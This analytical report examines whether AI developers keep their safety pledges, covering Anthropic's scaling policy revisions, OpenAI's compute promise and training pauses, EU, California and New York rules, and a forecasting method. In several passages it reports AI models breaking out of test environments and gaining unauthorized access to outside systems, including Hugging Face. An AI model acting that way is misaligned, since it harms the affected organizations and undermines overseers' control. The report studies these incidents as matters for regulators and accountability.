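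Still, Anthropic gave METR the material that exposed the gap. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to arrange an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic judges to be past the research threshold. When METR's reviews appeared, Anthropic had not yet declared that threshold met. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had earlier reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it removed nothing.

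The new policy also includes public safety goals that Anthropic says are not firm commitments. By April 2026 the company had launched its planned security research projects and finished a report on data retention. In October it announced that an automated system for finding jailbreaks had outperformed participants in its bug bounty, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that it had expressed only "moderate confidence" in reaching that goal. This record is better than the planning fallacy would suggest, but the company chose the goals and graded the results.

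### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

The research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns the overall pace of AI progress. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the usual pace, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. Two years of such progress in one year would multiply it by 81. The threshold is also met if AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

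Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its statements about the threshold appeared in securities filings. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in one filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction.

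This admission is more informative than a clean report would have been. Anthropic could have cited the doubt about current models to postpone it, and investors may not have welcomed it. But the admission had lighter consequences for Anthropic than it would have had a year earlier. Before February, doubling the pace of progress was the higher of two research thresholds in a policy that implied a pause if safeguards were not ready. Under version 3.4, reaching that threshold commits Anthropic to pursue its safety goals and submit risk reports to outside review, but requires a delay only if one of the two situations involving competitors applies. Anthropic had argued that it would be more candid if reaching a threshold had lighter consequences, and this episode is consistent with that.

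Eadicicco (2026) reported that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, requires a delay in two situations, and the stated reason for the pause matches neither. Anthropic seems to have used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April.

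The pause applies to releasing models but not to developing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that the industry should slow down but still called pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had already contrasted such calls with METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up. A release pause protects the public from misuse of a new model, but it does little about the danger that AI research accelerates inside the company, which the threshold was meant to catch.

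### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning the computing power it already had or had arranged to get.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly rejected its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and moved its work into other groups.

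The wording of OpenAI's promise left the company a great deal of room, even though the 20% figure sounded exact. It could have meant 20% of the company's 2023 computing power in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. Because the 20% was tied to the 2023 amount, it would be only 2% of the new total if OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold. The four years end in July 2027, so the company could also argue that the promise has not yet expired.

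That defense is weak. OpenAI made the promise to support a particular team, which no longer exists. The evidence about the team's budget comes largely from unnamed sources, but Leike's account agrees with it. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how much computing power the team received. The promise had no yearly minimum and no outside check, so managers could favor other projects without having to announce that they were breaking it.

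### A clause about competitors and two pauses

In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause of its own to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, ensure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Outsiders can confidently check only the public acknowledgment.

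OpenAI's clause resembles the one Anthropic had added six months earlier. Well before Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies had written that they might lower their standards if a competitor was careless.

Yet OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, Axios reported in an article on OpenAI's plans to rewrite its safety rules. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

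No earlier promise clearly required either pause. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In Seoul, it had also promised not to develop models whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. The September pause followed a failure to contain a model, and these promises would have required a halt only if OpenAI had also judged that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

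The pauses were also far less burdensome than those the old pledges might have required. OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days, while a pause under Anthropic's 2023 policy would have continued until the safeguards were ready. A company may accept a short delay with a clear technical purpose but refuse an open-ended one that lets competitors overtake it.

### What the texts of 2023 could have predicted

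| Promise made in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic would introduce ASL-3 safeguards when its models needed them | It did so in May 2025 |
| Anthropic would define tests for the next safety level in advance | It dropped the promise in March 2025 |
| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were inadequate | It removed the promise in February 2026, then paused general releases in November |
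| OpenAI would give 20% of its computing power to a safety team | The team reportedly never came close to 20%, and OpenAI dissolved it in 2024 |

A careful reader in 2023 could have guessed some of this. Anthropic had described the ASL-3 safeguards in detail and could introduce them on its own at a reasonable cost. It had left the higher levels mostly undefined, so nobody knew what they would require or cost. A reader who expected Anthropic to keep the detailed promise but not the undefined ones would have been largely right. OpenAI's text did not specify when the team would receive its 20%, which was a warning sign.

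The 2023 text would have been less help in predicting why Anthropic changed its mind. Competition from less careful developers was foreseeable, but the escape clause covered only an extreme emergency, so a reader who took it literally would have expected ordinary competition not to matter. The 2024 version was a much better guide, which suggests that revisions can be more informative than the original promise.

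The frameworks' texts did not indicate what form the pauses of 2026 would take. The Future of Life Institute had found in July that both companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, yet within five months both had paused something, so those changes did not rule out a pause. The frameworks may still have helped indirectly, because they gave each company staff and procedures for assessing danger. Anthropic says its policy pushed the organization to treat safeguards as launch requirements. That effect cannot be measured without a similar company that never had a framework.

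Four promises by two companies are also a small and unrepresentative sample, since they are well known partly because people argued about them. It is easy to find a pattern in the wording once the outcome is known. Someone who had read neither text could have predicted the outcome about as well by simply assuming that both companies would adopt affordable safeguards and avoid any that threatened their competitive position.

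### Whether an open revision is a broken promise

Anthropic has a good case that it didn't break its word in February 2026. It had always called the policy a living document, and it published the new version with its reasons. The Seoul commitments also let companies change their approach if they explained why. Anthropic changed the rules before concluding that any model had crossed the threshold, so it never released a model that its policy at the time told it to hold back. Since 2023, the pledge had also included an escape clause that would have allowed the company to continue anyway. Williams and Freund add that keeping the pledge and relying on the clause would have tempted Anthropic to play down the extra risk from its models. If outsiders treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will learn to keep impressive promises on paper and interpret them loosely.

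The opposing case is that the pledge to pause was valuable because it was supposed to hold when competitors were racing ahead and the company would rather continue. Anthropic removed it as its models were approaching the first research threshold, citing the same pressure the pledge was meant to withstand. The public, who would bear the risk, had no say in the change. Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was and did not correct them. That belief may have led employees to join the company and officials to hold back from regulating it. On this view, nobody should rely on a promise that a company can cancel just by announcing the change.

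The first argument is stronger as a judgment of honesty. Anthropic told people what it was changing, unlike the 320 companies that stopped reporting on their 2020 climate targets, and unlike OpenAI, which did not announce that its safety team would go without the computing power it had been promised. That openness is some reason to trust Anthropic's next public statement.

A forecaster needs to know whether a company will do what it said, so a withdrawn promise counts as one that failed to last. Otherwise a company could achieve a perfect record by revising each commitment shortly before it became binding. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted 29 months. Anthropic deserves credit for later deciding to pause releases, but that decision doesn't show that the pledge held, because by then the company had reserved the right to choose whether to pause.

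## From AI pledges to law: the EU code, California and New York

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because no law required the company to keep it. Other AI companies' pledges came shortly before a legal duty with a fixed start date. They are the closest AI equivalent to the claims companies made before the GDPR and the Sarbanes-Oxley audits. In the EU, companies pledged early compliance in 2024 and 2025, and in August 2026 a regulator gained the power to fine AI developers. In California, the largest developers have had to follow their own published safety frameworks since January 2026.

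### The EU's timetable

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. The rules most relevant to AI developers cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

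| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 25, 2024 | First companies sign the AI Pact |
| July 10, 2025 | Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties |
| August 24, 2026 | Commission sends its first formal requests for information |
| August 2, 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

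For one year, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. They have two years to bring older models into full compliance.

### The AI Pact and the rules that moved

The AI Pact is a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the EU's AI Act before its deadlines. More than a hundred companies signed initially, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). They included banks, carmakers and telecom companies as well as software firms. Data Phoenix's *Over 100 organizations have signed the voluntary commitments* notes that Apple and Meta were not among them. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reports that the number had passed 230 by December 2025.

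Each company pledged to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI, to identify which of its systems the act would probably class as high-risk, and to teach its staff about AI. The European Commission later announced that 100% of them had "initiated internal processes" on all three. Companies only had to start a process to be counted, and the figure covers only those that signed.

Two of the three pledges also concerned duties that the EU has since postponed or softened. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, delayed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products now start in August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that companies no longer have to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and need only support its development. It will therefore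 be at least another year before anyone can check whether companies that pledged in 2024 to prepare for the high-risk rules comply with them.

The Commission says that feedback on implementation informed the proposal for this law, and it counts this among the Pact's achievements. Companies that had pledged to comply early therefore helped to shape a law that gave them more time. They may have had good reasons, since the technical standards they needed were late and companies that tried to comply early would have noticed the problems first. But a pledge to comply early doesn't mean that a company wants the rule to take effect on time.

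The amending law left the main duties for general-purpose models largely unchanged, according to a guide by the law firm CMS (2026). The law also widened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Companies that made pledges about general-purpose models therefore still face the standard and the enforcement date they expected at the time.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

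The Code of Practice describes in detail how a developer can meet its duties for general-purpose models. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

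The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code and one that signed a single chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 13 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly declined | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, among others |

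xAI said that the code's other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that its copyright provisions went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

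Signing the code brought good publicity, and the Commission also promised signers less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits attract companies whether or not they are ready to comply. Signing also gives the AI Office a detailed standard to judge a company by, which should deter companies that expect to fail. However, the Commission said in 2025 that it would treat signers as acting in good faith if they did not fully implement the code at once, so an unready company risked little by signing during the first year.

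Because some companies refused to sign, the code is more informative than a pledge that everyone makes, but a refusal is not an admission that a company plans to break the law. Meta has the same legal duties as before and has said only that it will not use the code to meet them. xAI signed only part of the code, which shows more specifically which requirements it was willing to accept.

The Future of Life Institute's mid-2026 safety grades, described earlier, allow a rough comparison. The four graded companies that signed the whole code (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral) averaged 1.82 out of 4.3, and the other five averaged 0.84. But Mistral had the lowest grade of all nine, while Meta, which refused to sign, ranked fourth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also scored above Meta on the White House commitments before the code existed, so their signatures probably reflect practices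 they already had.

Mistral signed the code but by June 2026 had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. This does not necessarily break the code. Signers with the most advanced models must give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. The code may therefore give regulators more information than the Seoul commitments do, but give the public less.

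### The first months of enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, gain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists their subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he found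 the office very cooperative before August. He says it now expects companies to have used that time to prepare their documents and either sign the code or meet its requirements another way.

The first requests went to so many companies that the answers could eventually allow a fair comparison of signers with non-signers. The office has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models got out of their test environments that summer. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organizations' systems.

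Both companies had signed the code, and both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). It asked, among other things, whether the companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

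*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the companies broke the law, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers think the act therefore doesn't cover them. Bloomberg's sources said the companies might still have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. The exemption matters when judging the pledges, because a company can comply with every rule the Commission can enforce and still lose control of a model in its own laboratory.

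These incidents are poor evidence about whether signing the code predicts safe conduct. Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving models from Meta, which refused to sign. Companies with the most capable models have more opportunities for such accidents and are also the most likely to sign.

The AI Office may struggle to check what companies report. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy group, that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, Pour Demain and others complain that the act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The office has the legal tools for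 an outside test. Since August 10, a regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* has governed how the office obtains access to a model and appoints independent experts. But the office decides when to use these tools, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley audits happened every year at every large company.

### California makes a company's own framework binding

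California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident involving the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

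The framework must explain how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, reduces the risks, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. The law lets each company decide where a threshold should lie and what must happen when a model crosses it, then requires the company to meet the standard it has written.

A company can still change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new model by the day of release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report violations.

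SB 53 separately prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements by these companies about whether they follow their frameworks. Like the quarterly certification under Sarbanes-Oxley, this rule penalizes false claims without requiring anyone to check them. California exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, far less than the EU's maximum fine. Bad publicity and the internal documents that came out in court would probably damage a company more than the penalty.

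### The complaint about OpenAI's coding model

The first public dispute about the law came within weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul signers, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving its users or hiding its abilities. The group said the framework required these safeguards for a model at this level, Fortune reported that month.

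OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. Its tests suggested this model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI planned to clarify the text and said it was confident it complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, told Fortune that the passage did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

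The complaint is an allegation, and OpenAI's reading may be what its staff originally intended. OpenAI also disclosed that reading in the model's safety documentation. But anyone who relied on the framework before the release would have expected the safeguards. A promise is much weaker than it appears if the company can decide what it meant once the time comes to keep it.

Before 2026, a disagreement about one sentence in a safety framework would have been a matter for critics and journalists. Under the law, OpenAI had to defend its interpretation as legally compliant, and critics could cite a document that the company was obliged to follow.

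### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has opened registration for the companies the law covers.

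Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These audits will be the first scheduled outside tests required of every large developer that a state's law covers. Researchers could then compare companies' claims between now and 2028 with the auditors' findings, as they did under Sarbanes-Oxley, if the findings are made public in enough detail.

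### How a voluntary promise can become a liability

A US company can also get into legal trouble over a safety promise that no AI law required. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

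The FTC used this power against TRUSTe for skipping annual checks it had advertised. The company had been free not to mention the checks, but advertising them exposed it to liability. A first violation usually leads to an order governing the company's future conduct, and breaking that order brings fines. Google accepted such an order in 2011. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle allegations that it had broken the order by telling Safari users it would not place tracking cookies, then placing them.

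In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News said in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had reportedly asked for documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither company had been found to have deceived anyone.

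If the FTC brings a case, the wording of the promises will matter greatly. "We test every model before release" is a factual claim that the FTC could use documents to disprove. When a company says only that it intends to pause if necessary, the FTC would have difficulty proving that it never had that intention. A company that openly revises a promise has a defense, because customers could have read the new version. The FTC would also have to show that consumers cared about the statement, which is easier for a privacy claim than for a technical threshold in a safety framework.

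OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed their summer incidents, and both now face questions from regulators in Brussels and Washington. Other companies may conclude, as companies did under Sarbanes-Oxley, that it is safer to say less. The new state laws partly offset this incentive by making it an offense to stay silent about the most serious incidents.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic separated its voluntary commitments from its legal obligations under California's SB 53. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law. Its announcement, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considers best practice, even where the policy goes beyond the law or differs from it.

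| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Why it exists | Anthropic's own choice | SB 53 and similar laws |
| Changes | Whenever Anthropic decides | Material changes need a published justification within 30 days |
| Failing to follow it | Criticism, and liability if Anthropic misled people | Up to $1 million per violation in California |

Separating the two documents lets Anthropic set ambitious goals in its voluntary policy. A company that must comply with every sentence it publishes has reason to delete any goal it might miss. The disadvantage is that readers may mistake a promise in the voluntary policy for a legally binding one. If the Midas Project had made a similar complaint about that policy, it could not have relied on SB 53's duty to comply with the framework.

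However, SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements in any document, including Anthropic's voluntary policy, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could drop a voluntary promise, but it could not falsely claim to be keeping it.

### Truer promises or vaguer ones

Legal exposure should make companies more careful about false statements, but they can respond either by changing what they do or by claiming less. Sarbanes-Oxley prevented executives from claiming less, because they had to call their company's controls either "effective" or "not effective". California lets each company write the statement it will be liable for, so a company can say only that it "may consider" delaying a dangerous release, which is almost impossible to violate.

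There is little evidence yet that the laws have had this effect. Companies had been writing vague promises for years before legislators got involved. The frameworks in which Stelling and colleagues found such phrases date from 2025, before SB 53 applied, as does OpenAI's escape clause about competitors. SB 53 also doesn't convincingly explain Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its general promise to pause, because that promise was in the voluntary policy and Anthropic had already put its legal commitments elsewhere.

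In its reply to the Midas Project, OpenAI promised to clarify its framework. It could add a precise test for long-range autonomy or simply narrow the cases that require the safeguards. Either change would make the text clearer and a future complaint harder to win, but only a precise test would give outsiders a better idea of what OpenAI will do.

The Illinois audits will face the same difficulty. Auditors were able to expose weak financial controls because regulators had set one definition of a material weakness for all companies, but AI safety has no comparable definition. If auditors can check a developer only against its own framework, the developer with the vaguest framework will have the best chance of a clean report.

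## How to weigh a new AI safety pledge

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, anyone judging whether an AI company will keep a safety pledge has to rely on how earlier pledges turned out. The table compares the main cases. Its cost column is a rough judgment, because few researchers measured what keeping a pledge cost.

| Pledge | Who could check it | How specific it was | Cost of keeping it | Deadline and penalty | How the outcome was measured | What happened |
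|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley certifications | Auditors, from late 2004 | "Effective" or "not effective" | Moderate | Every quarter; prison, but rarely in practice | Yearly control reports | About 98% claimed effective controls in 2003, then 12% to 16% of larger companies failed |
| GDPR readiness forecasts | Nobody, since answers were anonymous | A date, but no shared meaning of "compliant" | High | May 2018; large fines, but few at first | Companies' own answers | 78% expected to comply, 28% said they did a year later |
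| "Reject" buttons on cookie banners | Anyone with the right software | Exact | Lost advertising data | Already law; few fines for years | Crawlers | 65% of sites with a button tracked visitors who refused |
| TRUSTe privacy seal | TRUSTe, which the sites paid | A list of privacy rules | Low | Yearly checks, many of them skipped | Automated tests for spam and spyware | Sites with the seal failed twice as often as others |
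| Responsible Care | Companies graded themselves | Over 100 practices, but no set cuts | Up to each company | Neither | Public emissions register | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Climate targets for 2020 | Readers of emissions reports | A percentage and a year | Varied | 2020; no penalty | Companies' own reports | 61% reported success, 8% a miss, and 31% stopped reporting |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Readers of company documents | Mostly vague | Mostly low | Neither | Companies' own documents | Average score of about 52% |
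| Seoul promise to publish a framework | Anyone | Exact on publication, looser on content | Low | February 2025; no penalty | Whether the document existed | 12 of 20 had published by December 2025 |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Outsiders, in part | Detailed | Moderate | When a model needed them; no penalty | Anthropic's announcements and reports | Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Mostly Anthropic | Undefined for the higher levels | Possibly very high | When safeguards were late; no penalty | Published versions of the policy | Anthropic withdrew it after 29 months |
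| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | OpenAI | An exact share, but no schedule | High | Four years; no penalty | Press reports and a former team leader | The team reportedly never came close |

### What the kept pledges have in common

Companies often publish a document or appoint someone as promised, but they less often follow through in their conduct. Half of the Seoul signers' frameworks lacked central elements, and many websites put up cookie banners but kept tracking people who refused. Companies behaved similarly under the GDPR, so the pattern appears in enough settings to rely on.

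Whether a firm keeps a pledge seems to depend more on how heavily the pledge burdens it than on how exactly the pledge is worded. Anthropic kept the promise whose burden it could manage and withdrew the one that might have let competitors overtake it, while OpenAI didn't keep its 20% pledge even though the figure was exact. American advertisers also backed away from Do Not Track when it looked likely to become expensive. But a pledge's burden is easier to judge in hindsight.

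A deadline lets people see whether a firm has kept its pledge, but it doesn't ensure that the firm will. Between six and eight of the sixteen original Seoul signers missed their deadline, and none of them risked a fine for it.

Several other lessons rest on a single case:

- Only the British cookie campaign links letters from a regulator to rapid, widespread compliance, and it had no comparison group.
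- Only Sarbanes-Oxley provides a number for how informative admissions are.
- The evidence that a strict private certifier can make a seal meaningful comes from BBBOnLine, where it depends on three bad websites.
- Anthropic's pause pledge is the only promise here whose revised text was clearly a better forecast than the original.

### A procedure

1. Split the statement into actions that somebody could check, and set aside the rest. Companies tend to keep the easy parts, so one verdict on the whole statement will mislead.
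2. Choose a reference class and find its base rate. The class should match the kind of action (publishing, hiring, spending or delaying) as well as the kind of company.
3. Ask whether a company that expected to fail would say the same thing. If it would, the estimate should stay near the base rate.
4. Look for admissions, and for money, time or freedom that the company has already given up. Both are harder to fake than a promise.
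5. Write down the date and the evidence that would count as success before the date arrives. Otherwise the company and its critics can each pick a favorable measure afterwards.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the two-page text calls for four layers of control at each company:

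- internal controls on models during training and use, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) quotes the signers as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

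The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column below suggests what an outsider could ask to see.

| Action | Date | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Who leads it, and whether it can delay a release |
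| Hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 | The auditor's name and the scope of its work |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | A public document with dates |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | The text of the standards |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | January 31, 2027 | Confirmation that it met, and who sits on it |

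All five actions concern staff, documents or meetings, which companies often deliver. None requires a model to behave differently by a certain date. The commitment to a board meeting is weaker still, since companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Several signers already had safety teams, so they may be able to meet the first commitment by renaming an existing team.

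Signing the accord is weak evidence on its own that a company will keep its commitments, because a company that expected to fall short could have signed just as easily. Signers gained an appearance with the president, and they face no penalty if they miss a date.

The signers' admissions are more useful. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed their own incidents. These disclosures are good evidence that the three companies' controls failed. They don't show that the other three signers had better controls, because a company that disclosed no incidents may have had none, missed them or kept them secret.

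Anthropic has also let METR read unredacted material and publish criticism of its risk report. A company that has already accepted an unfavorable outside review is more likely to accept another than a company that has only promised to accept one.

### A worked estimate for one action

For example, the promise to hire an outside auditor could count as kept if the company or the auditor publicly confirms the appointment by the end of 2026.

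The prior is the probability before considering the new pledge, and it depends on the reference class. All six companies promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and had done so by December 2025. The companies are the same and the task is similarly easy, but six is a small sample, and three of them had published before they promised. An assumed prior of 85% allows for both limitations.

Promises to let outsiders look for flaws are a less favorable class. In the scoring of the 2023 commitments, companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which suggests a second assumed prior of 35%.

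The likelihood ratio is also an assumption. Both priors come from companies that had already made a promise, so multiplying by the full value of a pledge would count the promise twice. The ratio should cover only the new evidence that the companies accepted a public date four weeks away. A company with no plan to hire anyone had some reason to resist that date, but it risked little by agreeing. A ratio of 1.5 seems generous enough, given that the ratios for clean certifications under Sarbanes-Oxley were only about 1.1 to 1.3.

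The first prior, 85%, is odds of 85 to 15. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 127.5 to 15, or 89%. The second prior, 35%, is odds of 35 to 65, which become 52.5 to 65, or 45%.

| Assumed prior | Ratio of 1 (the date adds nothing) | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| 35% | 35% | 45% | 62% |

The choice of reference class, which sets the prior, affects the estimate far more than the ratio does. Doubling the ratio from 1.5 to 3 raises the estimate by 5 or 17 percentage points, depending on the prior, while switching the prior changes it by 32 points or more. The higher prior is probably better for this action, because an auditor costs these companies little and the accord lets them choose their own. The number of companies with a confirmed auditor by the deadline will help show which prior is better, since we would expect five or six under the higher prior and two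 or three under the lower one.

All six companies accepted the same date, so their acceptance does not distinguish them. Anyone who wants to rank them has to use their records instead.

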